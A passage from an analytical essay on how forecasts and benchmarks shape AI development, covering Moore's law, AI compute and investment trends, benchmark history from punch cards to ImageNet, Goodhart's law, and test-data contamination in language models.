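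Many researchers would rather predict scores on benchmarks, the sets of tasks used to compare models, but a single curve doesn't fit all benchmarks. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of models on 12 benchmarks and found that scores followed different patterns for different skills and model families.

Another problem is that small models score close to zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address this by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly with hint size and training compute. The researchers fit one formula to all these scores, then set the hint size to zero to predict how a larger model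 will do unaided.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of its actual score, 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was off by 13 points. Across several benchmarks and families of models, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

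Van Adrichem and colleagues want developers to use such forecasts to choose designs, and safety teams to use them to anticipate dangerous abilities. Either use could make a forecast fail. For example, a team whose model is forecast to score 26% might add more mathematics to the training text to reach 40%. If the model then scores 40%, the forecast was wrong about the model the team built because the team acted on it, which is an example of counterperformativity. The forecast would remain untested for the original training plan, like the Imperial College team's warning about an epidemic without restrictions.

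## Moore's law and AI scaling as guides to investment

Developers can use a scaling law to predict what a certain amount of compute will achieve, but somebody has to pay for the compute first, and companies often commit the money years before the data centres exist. A forecast can influence that decision and may then come true partly because companies prepared for it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at regular intervals.

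### Three versions of one law

Gordon Moore managed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published his forecast in the trade magazine Electronics (1965). He based it on the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them but raises the risk that a flaw will ruin the chip, so the cost per component falls at first and then rises (Mollick, 2006). Moore found that the number of components that minimized this cost had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He predicted that by 1975 the number would reach 65,000, which is about 64 doubled ten times.

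That forecast proved quite accurate. In 1975 Moore, who had moved to Intel, slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Many later writers gave the figure as 18 months. Over a decade, these rates lead to very different chips:

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 102 times |
| 24 months | 32 times |

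Mollick argues that Moore's law seems accurate largely because people kept changing it. They also changed which chips they counted, and in the 1970s they came to plot mainly memory chips, which held more components than microprocessors. Moore's 1975 revision was partly lucky. He expected the old rate to last until about 1980, thanks to a new kind of memory chip. That chip failed because it was sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost at once. He was right that the number of components would then double every two years, but chips ended up with fewer than he had predicted.

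The long success of Moore's law is weak evidence of performativity, because revising a forecast to match events improves its fit without changing the events. To test for performativity, a researcher would have to take one version of the law and ask whether chips would have followed it if nobody had planned around it.

### How the industry planned around it

Suppose a chipmaker wants to halve the width of the wires on its chips in four years. It will need new lenses and masks to print the pattern, and new light-sensitive chemicals to print it on. Different companies make these products, and each product takes years to develop. A chemicals company that is ready two years early has no customers, and one that is two years late delays everybody else. Most of these companies could work to any reasonable date, provided the others were working to the same one.

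In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, published a roadmap of what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and when. The roadmap's baseline assumption was that Moore's law would hold for the next decade and a half, according to *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*. An international roadmap followed. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly quotes Raj Gupta, the head of a materials company, who said the association specified the performance it needed "and by which date".

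In a passage posted online under their names, Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describe how others used Moore's law. Laboratories put in extra effort when they risked missing a predicted value. Electronics firms used the law to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed chips nobody could make yet. Governments subsidised companies that might fall behind.

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other firms developed the right materials and equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law heavily and set up the roadmaps, which helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

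The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to a law passed by Congress. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, Cyrus Mody, another historian, explains the comparison by saying that the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to maintain Moore's law because it helped them coordinate. But he adds that even the heads of chip companies felt they had no choice, since each believed that competitors and suppliers were already committed. Barnes's account of money describes the same kind of loop, in which a shopkeeper accepts a coin because she expects her supplier to accept it.

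### What the materials allowed

Kelly thinks belief cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, he argues, solar panels and batteries should have improved as fast as chips, because investors would have been just as keen to believe in them. Both have become much cheaper since he wrote, so these examples are now less convincing. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* likewise warns that progress in electronics has led people to expect too much of other technologies.

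Kelly's argument about timing is stronger. The density of magnetic disks began growing exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article and about 50 years before anyone named the trend. Nobody had forecast this growth when it began, so belief in a forecast cannot have started it. Similarly, Moore was extrapolating growth in chips that had already happened, and his first forecast came true well before the industry had a roadmap.

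But Kelly accepts that money can change the pace of improvement. For about 35 years IBM, which owned the patents, improved disk density by around 25% a year, a comfortable rate that kept its profits high. Competitors with smaller disks then began to improve faster, and in 1990 IBM raised its target to 60%. Over ten years, density grows about ninefold at 25% a year and 110-fold at 60%.

IBM's experience suggests which forecasts can come true because people use them. A target that is too slow may last while one company controls the technology, but once that company has rivals, one of them will beat it. A target that is too fast fails because engineers cannot meet it. Several rates between those limits may be possible, and a shared forecast can help settle which one the industry follows. Guala similarly argued that arbitrage rules out large errors in option prices but leaves room for small ones.

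Kelly and Brock disagree less than they seem to, because the materials made steady miniaturisation possible while competition and planning affected its speed. Moore recalled that once chipmakers saw they were introducing a new manufacturing process every three years, they began aiming for every two to get ahead. "We changed the slope," he said. That change made the old forecast less accurate. It is an example of counterperformativity if chipmakers sped up because they knew the forecast.

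Mody ends by comparing Moore's law to MacKenzie's description of economics as "an engine, not a camera". Moore made a similar point in an interview quoted in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023), recalling that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". The case for effective performativity is strong, because companies planned their research around the law. Barnesian performativity is plausible for the years of the roadmap, but much of the evidence comes from the recollections of participants, some of whom had promoted the law, and there is no chip industry that developed without Moore's law to use as a comparison.

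### When promises become requirements

The Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip describe more generally how a promise about technology turns into a requirement. Researchers first suggest that a technology could do something useful. If funders find this credible, they set aside money and staff for it. The researchers then divide the promise into specific tasks, such as making a material that survives a certain temperature. By this stage, a laboratory that drops the work has to explain why, and a company that never started may worry about being left behind.

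Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* adds that alternatives without early support tend to stop being viable, so nobody can say whether they would have worked better. He also thinks that calling a trend a "law" makes it more persuasive, because the word suggests that the future is inescapable even when people have to bring it about.

Scholars in this field, the sociology of expectations, also use the word "performative". Nerlich (2017) quotes an article by van Lente and others, which helped to found the field and calls expectations "performative" because they attract people's interest. In MacKenzie's terms, a promise can be effective by attracting interest and money, but it is Barnesian only if the technology turns out more like the promise than it would have without it.

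Some past promises about AI attracted money but did not come true on time. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) describes how investors lost confidence in AI in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1990s, after researchers had promised too much. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain, mostly before the recent boom. They worried that hype would harm their research, but many admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding.

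### Growth in AI compute

AI now has a trend that resembles Moore's law. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, traces it to 2012, when a neural network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom won a major image-recognition competition. He cites an estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models has since grown four- to fivefold every year. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 1,000 to 3,100 in five years, compared with less than six if it doubled every two years, as in Moore's second version.

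Companies have achieved this growth mostly by buying more chips. MacKenzie quotes two bank forecasts of investment, both from 2025. Morgan Stanley expected companies to spend $2.9 trillion on data centres worldwide from 2025 to 2028, and Citigroup put all AI investment from 2025 to 2030 at $7.8 trillion. The second figure is more than the United States is likely to spend on defence over the same years.

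The best-known justification for such spending comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that companies could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains.

Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement. If the first step costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. A company that quadruples its resources every year improves its models at a steady rate, about 0.6 of a step a year. If it spends the same amount every year, it gets no further improvement from added resources, although better algorithms may still help.

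MacKenzie points out these diminishing returns. He suggests that companies keep spending partly because they expect the winner to take the whole market, and partly because they hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to something like human-level intelligence. Joly found that promoters of other technologies made similar arguments about urgency, warning that latecomers would get nothing.

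MacKenzie does not apply his own idea of performativity anywhere in the essay. He comes close when he remarks that scaling laws deserve to be taken seriously because people are spending so much because of them. But he treats the laws as empirical generalisations that might break down, and does not suggest that the spending makes them more accurate.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with help from over 100 experts, is more explicit about the laws' influence. It states that scaling laws have held over such a wide range of model sizes that many developers and investors use them to guide major investments. This supports effective performativity, but the statement is general. Measuring the size of the effect would require identifying particular investments that companies would not have made without the laws.

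### What more spending can change

A scaling law relates compute to loss but, unlike Moore's law, contains no dates. The AI counterpart of Moore's law is therefore the forecast that compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The next table combines this forecast with the corrected version of DeepMind's 2022 scaling formula, assuming that developers have enough new text. "Avoidable loss" is the part of the loss that a larger model or more data could remove.

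| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Avoidable loss | Years to get there at 5 times a year | Years to get there at 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 0.103 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 4.3 | 10.0 |

Investors can change how soon developers reach a given level of training compute by giving them more or less money. They can change the loss at that level only by funding research that finds a better method. Confidence in the growth forecast can therefore help it come true, but the accuracy of the scaling law doesn't depend on that confidence.

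(The table also shows that loss and Altman's "intelligence" are different things. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss that remains, so the reductions get smaller, from 0.053 to 0.034 to 0.023. Altman's steps are all the same size.)

Altman's claim conflates the two. The regularity that researchers have tested over many orders of magnitude predicts roughly how low the loss will be if a developer uses a given amount of compute. It doesn't predict whether anyone will provide the compute, or whether customers will pay enough for the result. Joly's point about the word "law" applies here, since investors may come to regard the growth in spending as equally reliable.

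As with Moore's law, the timing gives some reason to doubt that the growth forecast is Barnesian. Compute had been growing rapidly for years before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in 2020, so the law cannot have started the trend. OpenAI's founders already believed in scale in 2015, with what Altman has called an almost religious conviction. MacKenzie describes the 2020 paper as a check on a belief that the company had been acting on for years.

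But the early growth was cheap enough that a university laboratory could afford to go from two graphics chips to eight. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs now cost about $500 million in compute, and that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. A company that wants to spend that much has to persuade its investors, and a scaling law that has held so far is a good argument. The scaling law may therefore have mattered more for keeping the growth going than for starting it.

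Suppliers also have to prepare in advance, as they did for new generations of chips. MacKenzie mentions a 4.4-gigawatt gas-fired power station under construction near Homer City, Pennsylvania, to help meet demand from data centres. Its output will be slightly more than Scotland's peak winter demand. Such plants let AI companies build data centres that would otherwise have had no electricity. If the plants' owners relied on forecasts of AI growth, those forecasts helped make the growth possible. However, AI companies do not seem to have a shared schedule like the chip industry's roadmap, so it is harder to trace who acted on which forecast. Much of the spending may also be a response to customers' demand, which would have grown without any forecast.

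### Where the growth could stop

Bengio and colleagues calculate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 will use about 3,000 times as much as those of early 2026. They also cite forecasts that compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. At fivefold growth a year, compute would increase 125-fold in only three years.

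Electricity supply limits AI scaling, and investment can raise that limit only slowly. On current trends, the largest training runs of 2030 would need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues think the United States is building enough capacity for runs of around 10 gigawatts, which would cover the lower part of that range but not the top.

Text is harder to buy than compute. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, calls data "the fossil fuel of AI" because there is only one internet. Under Hoffmann's rule, 3,000 times the compute requires about 55 times as much text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and say that the largest training sets are already approaching that.

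Developers can also train models on video, or on text that other models have written. Model-written text works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other areas, adding poor data can make a model worse. Lonneke van der Plas, who works on language processing, told MacKenzie that a Maltese language model trained on everything available is much worse than one trained on carefully selected text. Much of the Maltese online is bad machine translation.

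Companies can also decide that more compute is not worth the money. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, according to Bengio and colleagues, but OpenAI discontinued it. Its successor, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train and did better on many tests. The expectation that each new model would use more training compute than the last was wrong in this case, even though the scaling law was accurate.

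A forecaster could preserve the growth trend by counting all the compute a company uses, including compute for answering questions and for research experiments, which have both become more important. But this would be a new forecast, just as Moore's law became a new forecast when people switched from one kind of chip to another to keep it going. Kelly noticed that people do the same with other technologies, plotting a different measure when one stops improving.

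Investors could also lose confidence. MacKenzie reports that the sums going into AI infrastructure have begun to cause concern in the financial markets. He points out that bubbles usually burst suddenly, although diminishing returns might suggest a slow deflation as each new model disappointed a little more. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly threatened to burst the AI bubble with a successful model developed using far fewer resources.

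A fall in share prices could slow the growth in compute. If a company's shares lose a quarter of their value, it has to sell a third more of them to raise the same amount. It may decide to build less instead, and slower growth would then give investors another reason to sell. This loop would resemble a bank run but move more slowly, because companies commit much of the money years in advance. Lower share prices do not by themselves show that anyone has cut spending.

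## How benchmarks direct AI research

People outside AI laboratories rarely look at a model's loss. They compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers who want a high score may take up methods they would otherwise have ignored, so a benchmark can influence research even though, unlike a scaling law, it doesn't predict anything.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a typical benchmark. In MNIST, a well-known early example, they are:

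- a problem: given a small grey image of a handwritten digit, say which digit it is;
- a dataset, with some images for training models and others held back for testing them;
- a metric: the share of test images that a model gets right;
- a leaderboard, which ranks models publicly by their scores.

The best methods now get about 99.87% of the MNIST test images right, so researchers consider the benchmark solved and have moved on to harder ones.

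### From punch cards to prizes

In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace benchmarking back to the early 1960s. Several laboratories had invented ways for computers to read handwriting, but each had tested its method only on its own examples. Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tested other researchers' methods on these characters. The inventors of one method had reported 78.4% accuracy, but it achieved only 19.6% on the cards.

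Highleyman offered to mail his handwriting data to anyone who paid for copying and postage. He warned that it was too incomplete to be a proper standard, but researchers adopted it as one. One of them trained his method on the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on the other ten, which is probably the first documented case of keeping training and test data apart.

Benchmarks became a condition of funding in the 1980s. Until then the American defence research agency, DARPA, had given leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. A researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that success was measured by how much a demonstration amazed people. In 1985, after many promises had failed, a DARPA manager proposed a contest in which teams would build systems to transcribe speech (Koch and Peterson, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*,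 2024). The team whose system was most accurate on unseen recordings would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model won easily. It dated from the 1960s, but linguists had looked down on it as "dumb engineering". The contests are good evidence of effective performativity, because DARPA used the scores to decide who got funding.

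Later contests were open to anyone. Netflix offered $1 million for the best recommendation algorithm. On Kaggle, Google's site for such contests, 2,516 teams were competing in December 2023 to detect essays written by language models. Orr and Kang compare a benchmark to a basketball court, whose standard lines make a win in Toronto comparable to one in New Orleans.

### From a gap in scores to a change in research

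A benchmark can change what researchers build through a series of steps, which Orr and Kang and Koch and Peterson describe between them:

1. A team tests a new method on some dataset, perhaps only because it is convenient. The method does well, and other researchers cite it.
2. Later teams have to use the same dataset to show that their own methods are better, so it becomes a benchmark.
3. The leaderboard shows which method is ahead. Researchers who need publications start from that method, since making a small improvement to the leader is the safest way to set a record.
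4. Reviewers come to expect record scores. Koch and Peterson found that these replaced theoretical novelty as the usual requirement for getting into the main conferences.
5. Companies and funders put money into the leading method, which pays for better software, more data and faster computers to run it.
6. The next models use that method too, and its lead grows.

Suppose method A scores 80% and method B scores 78%. Every 100 papers about A raise its score by 1 point, and every 100 about B raise its score by 1.5 points. If A's lead attracts 900 of the next 1,000 papers, A reaches 89% and B only 79.5%. Researchers will think they chose well, because A's lead has grown from 2 points to 9.5. If they had split the papers equally, B would have finished slightly ahead, by 85.5% to 85%. But the best score would also have been lower, so concentrating on one method has an advantage.

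### ImageNet and AlexNet

The best-known case is the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls it a "striking showcase" for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Entrants' systems sorted pictures from the web into 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. A system could make five guesses for each picture and was counted correct if any of them matched the label.

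Neural networks were out of fashion at the time. They were slow and awkward to train, and rival methods had better mathematical guarantees. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a network that a student had trained on two graphics chips in his bedroom, beat the other methods by about 11 percentage points. The gap was too large to be luck. With about 100,000 test pictures, chance would typically move a score by only about 0.1 of a point.

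AlexNet contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in design to LeNet, a 1989 network, but LeNet had about 10,000 parameters and AlexNet had 60 million. AlexNet's results suggested that researchers could improve neural networks just by making them bigger and giving them more data.

The field changed quickly. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for five approaches. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed flat and so shrank as a share of the fast-growing field. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create AlexNet, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who designed LeNet. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most machine-learning researchers had not expected the shift.

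### Whether neural networks would have won anyway

The timing suggests that the contest changed people's minds, but it may only have recorded progress that would soon have convinced them anyway. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that the benchmark was crucial. He says deep learning carried a stigma, and researchers might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a test that everyone understood. This is one expert's judgement about what would have happened without the benchmark.

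The delay might well have been shorter. Other researchers had shown a few years earlier that graphics chips could greatly speed up neural network training. Koch and Peterson also mention similar trends on other image datasets and in language processing. If AlexNet had never entered the contest, another large network would probably have won a contest soon afterwards.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the ranking of network designs depended on ImageNet in particular. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but otherwise made it as different as they could. They used unrelated categories that do not appear in ImageNet, and matched pictures to categories by their captions, without human labellers. They took nine network designs, from AlexNet to much more recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new pictures. Accuracy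 was far lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order.

This is strong evidence that researchers with a different large dataset could have arrived at the same designs. But all nine are neural networks that are famous partly because they did well on ImageNet. Researchers would soon have forgotten a design that did badly on ImageNet, even if it suited pictures like the new ones, so Salaudeen and Hardt could not have included it. The experiment also compares one benchmark with another, so it can't show what researchers would have built without a benchmark.

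ImageNet was therefore probably replaceable. There is a good case that it was effectively performative in changing when the field adopted neural networks, but a much weaker case that it determined whether the field would ever adopt them.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how much researchers rely on the same few datasets. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue, to study 26,691 papers on 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one.

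By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if the most popular dataset accounted for 60% of uses and the others for 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, raising the most popular dataset's share from 50% to 60% would produce roughly that increase. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

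Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Some concentration is unavoidable, because researchers can't compare methods unless they use the same test, and large datasets are expensive to make. Koch and colleagues suggest that the institutions behind the popular datasets may shape the whole field's research agenda, but they state that they did not test this. Their figures are ample evidence of generic performativity. To show an effect on research, they would need evidence that researchers would have worked on something else if a different dataset had been popular.

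Koch and Peterson come closer to showing how benchmarks direct research, using 45 interviews and an example. Papers in the 1990s often included a "learning curve", a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data looked good on these graphs even if its final accuracy was ordinary. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced them, so researchers now have less reason to develop methods that need little data. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement in scores, but nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

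But Koch and Peterson also give other reasons why the field narrowed. The rival methods could not use graphics chips or huge datasets as well, and the technology companies that took the lead after 2012 had plenty of both. A later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Large neural networks did well on accuracy, and they were so hard to understand that researchers had few other ways to judge them. On this account, benchmarks helped narrow the field, but nobody has separated their contribution from that of cheap computing.

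### Ideas that score badly at first

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the greatest harm this system does is invisible. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became the small bones of the middle ear. An idea may likewise turn out to be valuable for a problem that doesn't exist yet, but only if somebody keeps working on it until then. If researchers need high scores to publish and get funding, they may abandon an idea that scores badly today before that problem arises.

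They give several examples from AI:

- Around 2000, support vector machines, a simpler kind of model, did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and most researchers moved to them.
- Researchers tried neural networks for translation as early as 1997, but statistical methods held the lead until about 2014.
- The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by pitting two networks against each other, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. It became one of the most cited papers in the field.

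A new method also has to compete with an old one that researchers have tuned for years. In the example of methods A and B, a newcomer would have to beat A's 89% rather than the 80% that A scored when it was new.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have worked well for measuring whether machines can do intelligent things. They are more worried about using benchmarks to measure whether machines are safe or understandable, since people first have to agree on what would count as success. They propose long-term funding and publication venues that don't require comparable scores.

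These examples are weaker evidence against benchmarks than they look. Neural networks did badly around 2000 partly because computers were too slow for them, so the benchmarks accurately measured what worked at the time. The conference did accept the 2014 paper. AlexNet was also an unfashionable idea, and it got attention by winning a benchmark contest. A committee of experts might have dismissed it. All the examples are also of ideas that survived, but the argument is about ideas that were abandoned, and there is no way to count those or to know how many were worth pursuing.

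### Companies, regulators and buyers

Companies now announce new models in blog posts that list benchmark scores. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 companies and other developers highlighted in 139 releases during 2025. Of these, 146 appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 appeared in only one release.

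This is very different from the concentration that Koch and colleagues found in research papers up to 2020. It also complicates the idea that benchmarks steer what companies build. If a company trains a model first and then looks for tests on which it scores well, the model has influenced the choice of benchmark, not the reverse. Baack and colleagues lean towards this view, describing benchmarks as flexible marketing devices. A few benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, do appear in many releases and are more likely to be shared targets. Many supposedly general tests also consist mostly of science and mathematics, so companies may be pursuing similar abilities even when they report results on different tests.

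Some developers work towards particular scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The paper also describes how the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks, for instance to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" and so face extra duties. This could give a company a legal reason to care about its score.

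Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and report that scholars see benchmarks as "performative" because benchmarks affect how developers train and apply models. In MacKenzie's terms, this is a claim of effective performativity, which doesn't imply that benchmarks become more accurate. The review is a poor guide to how often benchmarks cause problems, because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately chose publications about their limitations.

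People choosing a model are often less impressed by benchmark scores than the companies that advertise those scores. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Academic researchers generally considered benchmarks a suitable measure of progress, and a new one could make a whole subfield grow. Those who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions because the tasks were too unlike their own. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score did not guarantee deployment, and some teams wrote their own tests. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that benchmarks influence what researchers study more than what customers choose.

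### Whether use can make a benchmark true

A benchmark can't be true or false, any more than a ruler can. A score is only a record of what happened when someone ran a model on the test, and nothing that researchers do later will change it. But people who quote a score usually mean more than that. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate the claims that people base on scores, each of which needs more support than the one before. For ImageNet, the evidence is roughly this:

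| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model will do about as well on new pictures collected in the same way | Models did 11% to 14% worse on a recreated test, but kept their order |
| Models with higher scores also do better on other image benchmarks | Mostly true |
| Models with higher scores are better at classifying images in general | Mixed |

The last two claims are about models as well as about a test, so they could become more accurate because people use the benchmark. That would be Barnesian performativity. (Use can also make scores less informative, for example when test questions leak into the training data.)

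In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) compared networks' ImageNet scores with their results on six practical tasks, such as spotting eye disease and identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Among networks that already scored above 70% on ImageNet, a further 10 points on ImageNet was associated with a gain of about 3 points on one task, 1 point on another, and half a point or less on the remaining four. Earlier studies had found more consistent gains, but Fang and colleagues noted that all 12 datasets in the best-known of those studies came from the web, like ImageNet's own pictures. ImageNet scores may have seemed to show a general ability partly because researchers checked them against similar datasets.

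Fang and colleagues also cite the best evidence of a Barnesian effect, a study by Tuggener and others that compared 500 network designs on several datasets other than ImageNet. When the researchers trained the networks from scratch, ImageNet scores were a poor guide to performance on the other datasets. The scores were a better guide when they started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Engineers often start this way and then adjust the network for another task, such as reading medical scans, which makes a high ImageNet score a more accurate sign of broader ability.

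This comparison is unusual because it tests the same claim with and without the practice that might make it true. But that practice is training on ImageNet, which is different from using ImageNet scores to choose between models. The effect also has limits. The networks that Fang and colleagues tested had all trained on ImageNet first, yet those with higher ImageNet scores did little better on four of the six tasks.

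AlexNet's victory led many researchers to the broader conclusion that neural networks were the best way to recognise images. They then neglected the alternatives, which may have made that conclusion more accurate. Nobody has developed those alternatives far enough to find out, and the same is true of the rivals of transformers.

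## When a benchmark's use makes it a worse measure

Training on ImageNet made ImageNet scores a better sign of wider ability, at least in one comparison. The opposite result is more familiar, and people usually explain it with Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once people try to use it to control something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies both versions to AI. For a benchmark, the regularity is that models with higher scores tend to be better at the skill the test covers. This regularity weakens if developers find ways to raise the score without improving the skill.

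When a benchmark becomes a worse measure because people use it, that is counterperformativity. It most resembles what MacKenzie and Bamford call gaming, as when banks looked for the riskiest loans that would still get a high credit rating. Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will get worse whenever people target it, but a claim of counterperformativity needs evidence in each case.

### What a ten-point gain can contain

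Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, and its successor answers 80%. The successor's training data included some of the benchmark's questions and many others in the same style. The older model's training data included neither. To find out why the successor scored ten points higher, a researcher writes two new tests and gives them to both models.

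| Test | Older model | Successor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| New questions, same format | 70% | 77% | 7 points |
| New questions, full written solutions | 62% | 66% | 4 points |

The successor gains 7 points on questions it has never seen, so 3 of the original 10 came from having seen the questions. Its gain falls to 4 points when it has to write out solutions, so another 3 came from practice with the format. The remaining 4 reflect broader mathematical ability.

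The researcher needs the older model's scores because the written test is harder. Without the 62%, the researcher might conclude that 14 points of the successor's 80% were spurious. The subtraction assumes that a point is worth about the same on each test, which is only roughly true. If each test has 1,000 questions, chance could typically move each gain by up to 2 points, so a real study would need longer tests or bigger differences.

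### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from text on the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. When these questions end up in training data, researchers call it contamination. This can happen unintentionally, and a popular benchmark is likely to appear in more places.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems. The researchers paid people to write 1,205 new questions and matched them to the originals by the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old questions and one new one identified the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also scored about the same on both tests.

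Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new questions. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that did 6% worse, solved more than half of the new questions, so it had not simply memorised answers.

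More direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four Chinese base models, meaning models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the benchmark's next questions and their answers, in order, and once reproduced a typo, "examble". It reproduced both question and answer exactly for 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K.

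The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last after the adjustment, but it may not be the weakest of the four. The adjusted score excludes all the leaked questions it solved, and it would probably have solved some of them without the leak. Testing all four on new questions would be fairer.

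### Practice with the format

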